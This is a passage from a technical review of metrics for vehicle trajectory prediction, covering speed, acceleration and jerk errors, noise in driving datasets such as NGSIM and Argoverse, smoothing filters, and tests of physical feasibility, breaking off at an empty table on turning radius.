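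Another option is to split velocity into forward and sideways parts. *VehDyn*, a benchmark for models that generate driving video, recovers the car's motion from each video and compares it with the motion in a simulator. Of its 12 models, Epona had the second-highest ADE (5.78 m) but the third-lowest error in forward speed during emergency braking (2.47 m/s). Its sideways speed error during lane changes was the highest, at 5.27 m/s. So Epona slowed the car fairly well but steered it badly, a difference that a single speed error would have largely hidden.

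### Values that the model outputs separately

Some models output speed or acceleration alongside positions, and these outputs may not agree. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Learning Velocity and Acceleration*, describe a pedestrian model that predicts position, velocity and acceleration in three separate streams. Because the predicted velocity and acceleration may not correspond to the predicted positions, they calculate "pseudo" velocities and accelerations from the positions during training and push these towards the most plausible of the separate outputs. Penalising disagreement directly worked between velocity and acceleration but gave unsatisfactory results between position and velocity.

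An error score can mislead when a model's outputs disagree with each other. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (2026) compares ways of correcting vehicle forecasts on inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. One of them, clamping, limits each output to a permitted range. Positions had no such range, so clamping left ADE and FDE unchanged. An error based on the clamped outputs could fall while the predicted positions still implied the same motion. The paper's own method adjusts the positions to fit a model of how vehicles steer, and it raised ADE by a factor of 1.57 to 1.83 over 3 s.

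Calculating everything from positions avoids this problem, and it is the right choice if the planner uses only positions. If the planner also uses the model's speed output, that output needs its own score.

The same question applies to recorded data, because many logs contain speeds as well as positions. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) recalculated each position from the recorded speeds, and each speed from the recorded accelerations. The mean mismatch was only 0.031 m for position and 0.016 m/s for speed, although individual positions were off by up to 0.60 m.

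Even with consistent data, mixing speeds calculated from positions with logged speeds creates an error. Two positions give the average speed between them, which corresponds to the middle of the interval, whereas a logged speed corresponds to a single instant. For a car braking at 4 m/s² with points 0.5 s apart, the average differs from the speed logged at either point by 1 m/s, so a perfect forecast would have a speed error of 1 m/s. At 10 Hz, the error would be 0.2 m/s.

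Units also need checking, because Huang and colleagues define velocity as the change in position per time step, without dividing by Δt. Pedestrian data usually has 2.5 points per second, so a velocity of 1 in these units is 2.5 m/s, and a jerk of 1 is 15.6 m/s³.

### Two predictions with the same ADE

A car drives along a straight road at a steady 15 m/s, and two models predict its next 3 s. The first prediction oscillates around the car's recorded position, moving up to 0.1 m ahead and then up to 0.1 m behind once every second. The second drifts ahead of the recorded position because its speed is too high by a constant 0.042 m/s.

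| Prediction | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Jerk error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0.064 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Drifting | 0.064 | 0.13 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |

ADE does not distinguish the two, and FDE is lower for the oscillating prediction because the oscillation passes through zero at 3 s. Yet the drifting prediction is almost perfect, while the oscillating one has the car alternately braking and accelerating at up to 3.9 m/s². A planner that reacted to this motion might brake for a car that was not slowing down. The main argument for adding the three motion errors is that they capture differences between forecasts that ADE and FDE do not.

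The result depends on the definitions above. If the same oscillation ran across the road instead of along it, the car would weave by 10 cm each way. Its velocity would still be wrong by 0.40 m/s on average, but its speed would be wrong by only 0.007 m/s, because a small sideways motion adds very little to a forward speed of 15 m/s. The acceleration error would be 2.5 m/s² if calculated from the acceleration vectors and 0.05 m/s² if calculated from the rate of change of speed. Detecting weaving therefore requires the vector form, or a separate sideways error as in *VehDyn*.

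### How errors grow with frequency

The numbers for the oscillating prediction follow from a general rule. Let the position error be a sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. Differentiating once gives the speed error, twice the acceleration error and three times the jerk error:

position: e(t) = A sin(ωt)

speed: e′(t) = Aω cos(ωt)

acceleration: e″(t) = −Aω² sin(ωt)

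jerk: e‴(t) = −Aω³ cos(ωt)

If the displacement error is a sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, the speed, acceleration and jerk errors have amplitudes Aω, Aω² and Aω³. Over whole cycles, the mean absolute value of a sine wave is 2/π, or about 0.64, of its amplitude. For A = 0.1 m and a period of 1 s, ω is 6.28 per second, and the mean absolute errors are 0.064 m in displacement, 0.40 m/s in speed, 2.5 m/s² in acceleration and 16 m/s³ in jerk.

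Changing only the period shows how strongly the later scores depend on it:

| Period of a 0.1 m oscillation | ADE (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Jerk error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.064 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 1 s | 0.064 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0.064 | 0.80 | 10 | 126 |

If the position error is a sine wave of fixed amplitude, halving its period doubles the speed error, quadruples the acceleration error and multiplies the jerk error by eight. Real errors are sums of slow and fast waves that each follow this rule, so jerk error mostly reflects rapid jitter. The rule also applies to rapid measurement noise in the recording.

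Subtracting successive positions to compute speed cancels any constant position error. A forecast that keeps the car 10 m too far ahead but at the right speed therefore has no speed, acceleration or jerk error, apart from any jump at the start. These measures can supplement ADE and FDE but not replace them.

Adding the scores without weights doesn't make sense either. For the 1 s oscillation, jerk error would make up 84% of the sum of ADE and the three motion errors. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds would also change the total.

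The sampling rate limits which oscillations the scores can detect. At 2 Hz, the rate used in NAVSIM, the points fall at 0.5 s, 1 s, 1.5 s and so on, exactly where the 1 s oscillation crosses zero. Every predicted point would coincide with the recorded one, and all five scores would be zero. With a phase shift, the points would capture part of the oscillation, so at this rate the scores depend on where in its cycle the oscillation happens to be sampled.

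### When the jerk error favours the wrong forecast

A low jerk error does not always indicate a better forecast. For example, a driver might start to brake 1 s after the prediction is made, with deceleration rising evenly to 4 m/s² over half a second and then staying there until the end of a 3 s horizon. One forecast has the same braking half a second late. The other has the car continuing at a constant speed.

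| Forecast | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Jerk error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same braking, 0.5 s late | 0.76 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| No braking | 1.22 | 6.2 | 2.06 | 2.33 | **1.33** |

The late forecast is more useful than the one that misses the braking altogether, because it at least gives the planner warning that the car ahead will slow down. It also does better on four of the five scores, but its jerk error is twice as high.

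This is because jerk is non-zero only while the braking builds up. The recorded jerk is −8 m/s³ from 1 s to 1.5 s, and the late forecast has the same jerk from 1.5 s to 2 s. The two periods do not overlap, so the late forecast is wrong by 8 m/s³ for a full second. It misses the recorded jerk for the first half-second, then predicts jerk that is not in the recording for the next. The forecast without braking is wrong only for the first half-second. Acceleration is less affected because the braking continues to the end of the horizon, so the recorded and late decelerations are both 4 m/s² for the last second.

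In this example, a forecast of the braking must be less than 0.25 s late to have a lower jerk error than a forecast of no braking. Few forecasts of another driver's decisions are that precise. Choosing models by jerk error alone could therefore favour those that never predict sudden braking, the event most important for planning. A brief tap on the brakes can cause the same problem for acceleration error if the predicted tap comes too late to overlap with the real one.

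The jerk error also differs from the amount of jerk in a trajectory. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports mean absolute jerk as a measure of ride quality, without comparing it to a recording. The forecast with no braking gets a perfect score of zero by that measure, while the recording and the late forecast both have 1.33 m/s³. The measure is suitable for judging the comfort of a car's own passengers, but a forecast of another vehicle's emergency stop should have high jerk.

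The same paper measures jerk both within each planned trajectory and across the steps that the car carries out, a distinction that also matters for the five scores. A planner repeatedly issues a new trajectory, and the car carries out only the first step of each. Even if every trajectory is smooth, successive ones can disagree, making the car lurch as it switches between them. A jerk error for a single forecast corresponds only to the measurement within a trajectory.

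### L1 error compared with RMSE

Researchers could also use the root mean square error (RMSE) for speed, acceleration and jerk. *VehDyn* uses it for velocity, on the grounds that it reflects severe local inconsistencies as well as overall accuracy.

RMSE gives large errors more weight than L1 error does, which is an advantage for rare, serious mistakes. Over a 6 s horizon, a constant acceleration error of 1 m/s² and an error of 6 m/s² that lasts for only one second both give an L1 error of 1 m/s². The RMSE is 1 m/s² for the constant error and 2.4 m/s² for the brief one, which could be a missed emergency stop.

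RMSE's sensitivity to large errors is a disadvantage when a large value comes from a recording fault. If 29 jerk errors are 1 m/s³ and one faulty value is 30 m/s³, the L1 error is 2.0 m/s³ and the RMSE is 5.6 m/s³. Without the faulty value, both would be 1 m/s³. Differencing turns small position faults into large jerk values, so L1 is the safer choice for jerk. The case for L1 is weaker for speed, where recordings are more reliable.

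RMSE does not correct the ranking in the late-braking example either. The gap narrows, but the jerk RMSE is still higher for late braking (4.6 m/s³) than for no braking (3.3 m/s³).

The choice between mean absolute error (L1) and RMSE also changes how large an improvement appears. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) reports both for the same forecasts of a vehicle's heading 3 s ahead. A constant-velocity model had a mean absolute error of 11.0° and an RMSE of 22.2°, while a recurrent neural network had 1.4° and 4.4°. The network's error was therefore about eight times smaller by mean absolute error but five times smaller by RMSE. Its RMSE was more than three times its mean absolute error, which suggests that it was nearly right for most vehicles and badly wrong for a few.

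The name of an error measure does not always show how a paper calculated it. *DriveCode* (2026), which tests a driving system built on a language model, defines its speed error as a mean absolute difference. It then states that its implementation calculates a normalised L2 norm of the individual errors, which involves squaring them.

### Wasserstein distance

L1 and RMSE compare predicted and recorded values at the same moment, while the Wasserstein-1 distance compares the two distributions of values and ignores when each value occurred. For equal numbers of predicted and recorded accelerations, it is the average absolute difference after sorting each list from lowest to highest and pairing the values in that order. No other pairing gives a lower average, so the distance can never exceed the L1 error on the same values, and figures for the two are not interchangeable.

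Ignoring time removes the problem with late braking. The late forecast contains the same jerk values as the recording, so its jerk distance is zero, compared with 1.33 m/s³ for the forecast with no braking. The distance still detects jitter. In the oscillating example, every recorded acceleration is zero, so the order of the values makes no difference and the acceleration distance equals the L1 error of 2.5 m/s².

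But the distance can also be zero for a forecast that is badly wrong. Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² for 1.5 s and then accelerates at 3 m/s² for 1.5 s, but the forecast has it accelerate first and then brake. The forecast contains the same accelerations in a different order, so the distance is zero. However, the L1 acceleration error is 6 m/s², and the forecast's final position is 13.5 m too far along the road.

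Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EWMBENCH*, use this distance to assess videos of robot arms. They track the end of the arm in each generated video and compare its velocities and accelerations with those in a real video of the task. Their "dynamic consistency" score is:

0.007 × VR / W(v) + 0.003 × AR / W(a)

W(v) and W(a) are the Wasserstein distances for velocity and acceleration. VR and AR compare the ranges of predicted and recorded values by dividing the smaller range by the larger. A video in which the arm barely moves would have a small range and therefore score lower. Unlike with the L1 errors, higher scores are better. The formula does not include jerk.

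Hu and colleagues tested the score by damaging trajectories. Adding outliers and repeating frames both lowered it. Reversing the sequence did not lower it significantly, as the definition implies, because a reversed movement contains the same speeds. Only a separate measure that accounts for order showed a clear drop. The researchers consider the lack of strict time alignment a strength because it makes the score more robust. That trade-off is sensible for a robot arm that can place a cup a little early or late, but timing matters more in traffic, where the forecast of braking half a second late was already 3 m out after 3 s.

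*Direction-Aware Kinematics-Conditioned Graph Hypernetwork for Human Trajectory Prediction* (Shebly, Sarhangzadeh and Oner, 2026) applied the distance to jerk as well as acceleration. Its model forecasts pedestrians' movements using kinematic conditioning, so the influence of each neighbouring person depends on relative motion, such as how quickly the two are approaching each other. Training also includes a smoothness penalty on changes in predicted velocity. The researchers removed each component in turn and averaged the results over three training runs.

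| Version of the model | Acceleration distance (m/s²) | Jerk distance (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.228 | 0.996 |
| Without kinematic conditioning | 0.297 | 1.311 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 0.540 | 2.477 |

Removing kinematic conditioning while keeping the smoothness penalty raised both distances by about 30%. The researchers conclude that smoothing alone does not explain the realistic motion, and the figures support this. Removing the conditioning also made position less accurate, raising the best-of-20 ADE from 0.21 to 0.33 m. Smoothing had the larger effect on motion, since both distances more than doubled without it.

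The jerk distance was between 4.4 and 4.6 times the acceleration distance in every row, so either column alone would have led to the same conclusion. The pedestrian data has points 0.4 s apart, so each jerk value spans 1.2 s and misses brief changes in motion. None of these figures is a target for cars, because cars move faster and researchers usually record them at higher rates.

### What vehicle studies report

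Vehicle studies tend to report one or two of the motion errors, often in a form other than L1. *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019), an early example, gives mean absolute errors for position and velocity near signalised junctions. It also gives the error at the final point and a time-weighted error, which is the mean error weighted by the time since the forecast began. For the drifting prediction above, the mean, time-weighted and final position errors would be 0.064, 0.085 and 0.13 m. The errors in the paper's results increase in the same order, as expected when errors grow with time.

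| Source | What moves | Motion quantity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* | Other vehicles | Velocity | L1, time-weighted L1, final error |
| *DriveCode* | The car itself | Speed | Defined as L1 |
| *VehDyn* | A car in generated video | Forward and sideways velocity | RMSE |
| Wang and colleagues (*ScenePilot-4K*) | The car itself | Acceleration | Relative error |
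| *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* | The car itself | Jerk | Mean level, no recording |

*VehDyn* provides the clearest figures on whether a motion error adds information to ADE. LTX-Video 2.5 had the lowest ADE of the video models, 1.67 m, but a forward speed error of 3.22 m/s. DrivingWorld had a slightly higher ADE, 1.91 m, but a speed error of only 1.42 m/s. The comparison is not quite even, because ADE covers all the manoeuvres while the speed error covers only emergency braking, and because DrivingWorld received trajectory data as input while LTX-Video received a caption. Recovering speed from video is also imprecise. Real footage from the simulator, put through the same process, had a speed error of 0.90 m/s, but the gap between the two models is twice that.

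The relative error in *ScenePilot-4K* divides each acceleration error by the size of the recorded acceleration, so a trivial error can score worse than a serious one. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the model predicts 3 m/s², the relative error is 50%. If the car's speed is nearly constant, with an acceleration of 0.05 m/s², and the model predicts 0.15 m/s², the relative error is 200%, although the difference is too small to matter. The L1 error is 3 m/s² in the first case and 0.1 m/s² in the second, which correctly ranks the braking error as larger.

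A forecast of constant speed is a useful reference point because its relative acceleration error is always exactly 100%, unless the recorded acceleration is zero. The benchmark's scale is based on the errors of several baseline models. A quarter of their relative acceleration errors were above 131%, which is worse than predicting constant speed.

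## Measurement noise in the recorded paths

The recorded positions of other vehicles are usually off by a few centimetres, and occasionally by a metre or more, but the formulas for speed, acceleration and jerk treat every recorded position as exact. An error of a few centimetres barely affects ADE or FDE, but it can account for nearly all of a jerk error.

### How differencing amplifies noise

Suppose that each recorded position along a straight road is the true position plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and that errors at different times are independent. The variance of a weighted sum of such errors is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Speed uses two positions with weights of 1 and −1, acceleration uses three with weights of 1, −2 and 1, and jerk uses four with weights of 1, −3, 3 and −1. The standard deviations of the noise are therefore:

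speed: √(1 + 1) · σ/Δt = √2 · σ/Δt

acceleration: √(1 + 4 + 1) · σ/Δt² = √6 · σ/Δt²

jerk: √(1 + 9 + 9 + 1) · σ/Δt³ = √20 · σ/Δt³

For σ = 5 cm, the results depend heavily on the sampling interval:

| Quantity | Noise at Δt = 0.1 s | Noise at Δt = 0.5 s | L1 error of a perfect forecast at Δt = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 12 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
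| Jerk (m/s³) | 224 | 1.8 | 178 |

The last column gives the errors for a forecast that matches the true motion exactly. These values assume normally distributed noise, whose mean absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations. The forecast has an ADE of only 4 cm but a jerk error of 178 m/s³. By comparison, hard braking that reaches a deceleration of 8 m/s² in 0.4 s produces a real jerk of 20 m/s³.

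Making the interval five times longer divides the jerk noise by 125, but it also removes much of the real jerk.

### Correlated errors, timing errors and parked cars

Real position errors are seldom independent from one moment to the next. A Kalman filter, for example, carries part of each error over to the next. If each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new random part, and σ is still 5 cm, the noise at 10 Hz falls to 0.22 m/s in speed, 3.2 m/s² in acceleration and 56 m/s³ in jerk. It falls because slowly changing errors largely cancel when successive positions are subtracted. Errors that alternate in sign produce more noise than the formulas predict.

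Timing errors have a similar effect to position errors. If a car travels at a steady 15 m/s and one interval lasts 0.12 s, but the calculation assumes 0.1 s, the car appears to speed up to 18 m/s, an acceleration of 30 m/s². Yao found that 23% of the trajectories in Argoverse 1 did not match the nominal timing. Some that should have lasted 5 s lasted more than 25 s.

Noise also makes slow cars seem faster than they are. Speed cannot be negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. With 5 cm of independent noise along each axis at 10 Hz, a parked car appears to move at 0.89 m/s on average. At 15 m/s, the same noise adds less than 0.02 m/s to the average speed. The US Federal Highway Administration describes a systematic trajectory error of this kind that grows as vehicles slow down. It also warns that the order of smoothing and differencing affects accuracy. For the parked car,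 averaging ten successive positions before calculating speed reduces the false speed to 0.09 m/s, while averaging the calculated speeds leaves it at 0.89 m/s.

Using the logged speeds instead may not reduce the noise. In *Predictive Planner for Autonomous Driving with Consistency Models*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2025) used only the positions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset because the logged speeds and headings were noisy and might not fit the equations of motion. They had to calculate acceleration from those positions, and accepted that this also added noise.

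### The accuracy of the NGSIM highway data

NGSIM's software extracted each vehicle's position from synchronised video every 0.1 s, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) described the recordings as the most detailed and accurate field data of their kind, but later studies were much less favourable.

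In *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy*, Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo (2011) tested all the NGSIM datasets for implausible jerk, disagreement between quantities that should be consistent, and rapid fluctuations that a real car could not produce. In one consistency test, the gap between a vehicle and the one ahead was physically impossible for 4.0 to 12.4% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

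*Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014) reports that, in the raw data from one recording of Interstate 80 in California, 7% of accelerations were below −5 m/s² and 13% were above 3 m/s². The differences between the raw positions and a cleaned version had a standard deviation of 0.52 m. If those errors were independent, the acceleration noise would be about 127 m/s², far more than the raw data contain. The formula for independent errors fails here because, as Punzo's analysis shows, the errors were correlated over time and did not follow a normal distribution.

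These errors matter much less for averages. When Punzo averaged speeds over 10 m of road and 10 s of time, the raw and cleaned data looked almost the same. A half-metre position error is also tolerable when forecasts miss by 5 m after 5 s, as Mercat and colleagues' constant-velocity forecasts did on NGSIM. But a jerk error calculated from the raw positions would mostly measure noise. Punzo found that only five of 19 journal papers since 2012 that used NGSIM trajectories had filtered them.

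Montanino and Punzo (2013), in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, argue that ordinary smoothing reduces the effects of position errors without removing the errors themselves. In data recorded at 10 Hz, a single point 1 m out of place creates a false acceleration of 200 m/s². Averaging each position with its two neighbours on either side reduces the peak to 20 m/s², which is still impossible, and spreads the error over five points. Their method first removes the outliers and rebuilds the missing stretch using the distance travelled and the physical limits of cars. It then filters the remaining noise. A later version also keeps the gap to the vehicle in front physically possible.

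A plausible reconstruction may still be wrong. Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, acknowledge that nobody knows the true trajectories, so they could not check directly whether their reconstruction was more accurate than the raw data. Instead, they fitted models of driver behaviour to both datasets and simulated the traffic. The models fitted to the reconstructed data reproduced the observed congestion better, mainly because of lane changes. This supports the reconstruction as a whole but is weak evidence for the accuracy of any one car's jerk. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, conclude that no amount of cleaning or interpolation could correct the errors in the published data.

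### Noise estimates for newer datasets

Newer recordings are considerably less noisy. Yao estimated their noise by modelling each trajectory as a smooth polynomial curve plus random error and finding the noise levels that made the recorded positions most probable. A separate check smoothed each trajectory and flagged it if the smoothed position was more than 2 m from the recorded one, or if the car's acceleration was outside the range −10 to 6 m/s². The table gives results for 5 s trajectories. Its third column combines Yao's estimates of the noise that grows with distance and the noise that does not.

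| Dataset | Noise in the recording car's own position (cm) | Noise for a vehicle 20 m away, along the line of sight (cm) | Other vehicles' trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 2.4 | 24 | 6.8% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Waymo Open Motion | 0.8 | 3 | 0.05% |

The recording car's position is more accurate than other vehicles' positions because it comes from satellite positioning and motion sensors, while the car has to detect and track the other vehicles from a distance. For Waymo data at 10 Hz, the independent-noise formula gives a jerk noise of 36 m/s³ for the recording car and 143 m/s³ for a vehicle 20 m away. Both figures are probably too high, because tracking filters correlate the errors. Yao's method also assumes independence, and it counts as noise any real movement that the polynomial cannot follow.

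Noise is a small part of position error in these datasets. On Argoverse 2, the polynomial curves differed from the recorded positions by an average of 5 cm along the road for 5 s trajectories and 9 cm for 8 s trajectories. These figures include noise and any mismatch between the curves and the true motion. QCNet, an accurate predictor in Yao's comparison, had a much larger error, with a best-of-six minADE of 64 cm over 6 s.

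### Impossible motion in Argoverse 2

In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) checked Argoverse 2 trajectories against physical limits. For vehicles, the limits were an acceleration of 8 m/s² in either direction and a curvature of 0.3 per metre (a turning radius of 3.3 m). A trajectory failed if any step exceeded a limit. They applied the same test to predictions from HPTR, a neural network, and from their own model, TPK.

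| Trajectories | Steps over the acceleration limit | Steps over the curvature limit | Trajectories with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded (validation data) | 0.6% | 8.7% | 27.0% |
| HPTR predictions | 3.4% | 14.0% | 88% |
| TPK predictions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest recorded vehicle acceleration was 202 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. An error of only about a metre in one recorded position is enough to produce this value.

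Curvature violations were much more common than acceleration violations, probably because of slow or stationary cars. A car moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in 0.1 s, so a 1° heading error between two points is enough to exceed the curvature limit. Yao also reports that stationary vehicles in the recordings often shift and rotate slightly.

The share of impossible trajectories depends on whether researchers smooth the data before checking. Baden and colleagues found that 11.0% of recorded trajectories broke the acceleration limit, whereas Yao's check flagged 0.9% of vehicle trajectories from the same dataset. The limits and trajectory lengths differed somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from Yao's smoothing. It is also hard to tell how severe a violation is from the fact that a limit was broken. Baden (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory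 Prediction*, the thesis behind *TPK*, illustrates impossible motion with a car that suddenly reverses for a second while travelling at 100 km/h. A predicted position that alternates between 2 cm ahead and 2 cm behind at 10 Hz also reaches an acceleration of 8 m/s², but a planner could smooth it.

### What the kinematic layer cost

TPK makes violations impossible by predicting how a vehicle accelerates and turns instead of predicting its positions directly. A function confines the network's outputs to the permitted range. A kinematic layer, which is a fixed set of equations of motion, then uses them to calculate each new speed, heading and position from the previous ones.

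This came at some cost in accuracy, but differences in training make the size of the cost hard to judge:

| Model | Training loss | Passes through the data | minADE, best of six (m) | Predictions with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official HPTR | Negative log-likelihood | 75 | 0.69 | 87.7% |
| Retrained HPTR | Huber | 15 | 0.82 | 99.6% |
| Retrained HPTR with kinematic layer | Huber | 15 | 1.05 | 0% by design |
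| Full TPK | Huber | 30 | 0.90 | 0% |

The official HPTR had far more training than TPK, and a loss that rewards assigning high probability to the recorded positions. Baden and colleagues could not easily use that loss with their kinematic layer, so they retrained HPTR with the Huber loss, which penalises the distance between predicted and recorded positions. TPK's minADE was 0.90 m, 10% higher than the retrained HPTR's 0.82 m. But TPK had twice as much training as the retrained HPTR, and new layers for interactions between road users. With equal training, adding the kinematic layer alone raised minADE by 28%, to 1.05 m.

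### Whether predictors copy noise

Baden and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to sensor noise in the recordings. They argue that an unconstrained network learns to reproduce this noise because doing so brings its output closer to the recorded positions, which a model that obeys physical limits cannot do. To support this, they steered their kinematic model along each recorded trajectory as closely as they could. The average error was still 0.21 m, which they treat as the lowest error a constrained network could achieve. However, their method chose the best control input one step at a time, so planning ahead might have reduced the error further.

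The explanation is plausible for errors that follow a pattern. If parked cars in the recordings often rotate slightly, a network can learn to predict that rotation. But it cannot predict whether the next random error will be 5 cm forwards or 5 cm backwards, and guessing would increase its average error.

Copying also does not explain why 88% of HPTR's predictions broke the limits when only 27% of the recordings did. Much of the excess is probably the network's own jitter. A loss based on position hardly penalises a 2 cm error, even if the error changes sign at every step. The official HPTR was also more accurate than the retrained version and broke the limits less often, so in that comparison better accuracy did not come with more violations.

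Yao's thesis reports a cleaner test, comparing two versions of a generative model trained on Argoverse 2 with the same settings. One version represented trajectories as polynomials and the other as lists of points. Yao scored the best of 32 predictions for each whole scene over 4.1 s, on Argoverse 2 and then on Waymo data that neither version had seen.

| Version | Error on Argoverse 2 (m) | Error on Waymo data (m) |
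|---|---|---|
| Points | **0.155** | 0.458 |
| Polynomials | 0.188 | **0.348** |

The point version was more accurate than the polynomial version on Argoverse 2, the dataset it had trained on, but much less accurate on the other dataset. Part of its advantage must therefore have come from peculiarities of Argoverse 2. Noise may be one of them, though the datasets also differ in their maps and traffic. The polynomial version produced more realistic motion on both datasets, according to a Waymo benchmark that compares the speeds and accelerations of predicted and recorded vehicles.

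Scoring HPTR and TPK against both raw and carefully cleaned recordings would test the copying explanation more directly. If HPTR gains from copying noise, its advantage should shrink on the cleaned recordings.

### Smoothing filters and polynomial fits

Researchers can reduce noise before calculating the motion errors, but every method relies on an assumption about how cars move. A moving average replaces each position with the mean of its neighbours. A low-pass filter removes fluctuations above a chosen frequency, on the assumption that real driving changes more slowly. Punzo tried cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.25 Hz on one NGSIM vehicle and judged both inadequate. The 0.25 Hz cut-off removes most motion that repeats more often than every four seconds.

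A Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which Yao used to find faulty tracks, runs a Kalman filter forwards through the recording and then corrects the estimates backwards from the end. Each smoothed position therefore depends on later measurements as well as earlier ones. This improves the reference trajectory, but if researchers smooth the past and future together, the predictor's input can contain information about the future it is meant to forecast. For example, if a driver brakes 0.2 s after the moment of prediction, a centred moving average 1 s wide makes the vehicle appear to start slowing 0.3 s before that moment. Researchers can avoid this by smoothing the input with past measurements only.

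A polynomial fit replaces the whole trajectory with one smooth curve. The degree of the polynomial determines how much the curve can bend and what jerk it can have. A polynomial of degree 2 has no jerk, one of degree 3 has constant jerk, and one of degree 5 has jerk that follows a single parabola. To choose the degree, Yao used a criterion that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For 3 s vehicle trajectories, it selected degree 5 on Argoverse 2, 4 on Waymo data and only 2 on the noisier Argoverse 1. A degree-2 reference would be a reasonable summary of position on Argoverse 1 but useless for evaluating jerk, since any forecast with constant acceleration would have zero jerk error.

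### How a filter can change a ranking

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s starts to brake 1 s after the prediction is made. Its deceleration reaches 8 m/s² in 0.4 s and stays there until the end of the 4 s horizon. The first forecast matches this motion exactly. The second brakes more gently, starting at 0.7 s and taking 1 s to reach 8 m/s². The third has no braking. The table shows the jerk error of each forecast, in m/s³, against three references.

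| Reference | Correct forecast | Gentle braking | No braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True motion | **0** | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Raw recording at 10 Hz, with 5 cm of independent noise | about 178 | about 178 | about 178 |
| True motion, averaged over 1 s | 2.4 | **0.4** | 2.0 |

When the forecasts are scored against the raw recording, noise reduces the correct forecast's expected advantage over gentle braking from 2.4 to about 0.04 m/s³.

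Smoothing reverses the ranking of the forecasts. The 1 s average reduces the peak jerk from 20 to 8 m/s³ and makes the braking appear to start half a second early, so the reference resembles the gentle forecast more than the true motion. The correct forecast scores worse than even the forecast with no braking.

No single setting of this filter both removes the noise and keeps the braking. A weaker filter would preserve more of the braking but leave more noise. If the original errors are independent and 5 cm in size, even the 1 s average leaves jerk noise of 17 m/s³, about as large as the real jerk in this example.

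Papers that report jerk errors should therefore name the filter and its settings, and give the jerk error between the raw and smoothed recordings to show roughly how much of a score could be noise. They should also repeat the model comparison with a weaker and a stronger filter. If the models' ranking changes, the jerk error is not good evidence that one is better than another.

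## Tests of whether a predicted motion is physically possible

The five scores all measure how close a forecast is to a recording. A test of physical feasibility instead checks whether a real vehicle could perform the predicted motion. It compares the forecast with limits set by the vehicle's tyres, steering, brakes and engine, so it needs no recording.

### Close but impossible, distant but possible

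Suppose a car drives straight at a steady 20 m/s for 6 s, and a noise-free log records its position ten times per second. One forecast matches the log except at a single point near the middle, where it places the car 8 cm too far ahead. A second forecast has the car braking at a constant 3 m/s².

| Forecast | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Highest acceleration (m/s²) | Possible? |
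|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point 8 cm out of place | 0.001 | 0 | 0.53 | 16 | No |
| Steady braking | 18.5 | 54 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Around the misplaced point, the first forecast has accelerations of 8, −16 and 8 m/s². An emergency stop on a dry road reaches only about 8 m/s², so no ordinary car could follow this forecast. Its mean acceleration error stays low because the other 57 values are exact. The second forecast describes a different manoeuvre from the recorded one, so its error is nearly six times as high, but any roadworthy car can brake at the 3 m/s² it requires.

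A physically impossible forecast can still be useful. An 8 cm error would not harm a planner that uses only positions, whereas the second forecast puts the car 54 m too far back.

### Minimum turning radius

A car's steering sets the tightest circle it can drive. In the simplest model, the rear axle follows a circle of radius L / tan γ, where L is the distance between the axles and γ is the angle of the front wheels. With axles 2.8 m apart and wheels at 45°, the radius is 2.8 m. Researchers usually calculate the curvature, 1/radius, at each point of a predicted trajectory and reject the whole trajectory if the curvature exceeds the car's limit at any point.

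*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) checks whether predicted trajectories turn more tightly than a vehicle can. It assumes a maximum steering angle of 45°, which gives a midsize saloon a minimum turning radius of about 3 m. The researchers tested four neural networks without physical constraints, forecasting 6 s ahead on 240 hours of recordings from Uber's self-driving division. Between 20.7% and 27.3% of the predicted trajectories turned too tightly.

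Song, Luan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning*, applied the same 3 m limit to 3 s forecasts on Argoverse 1:

| Model | minFDE, best of six (m) | Trajectories that turn too tightly |
|---|---|---|
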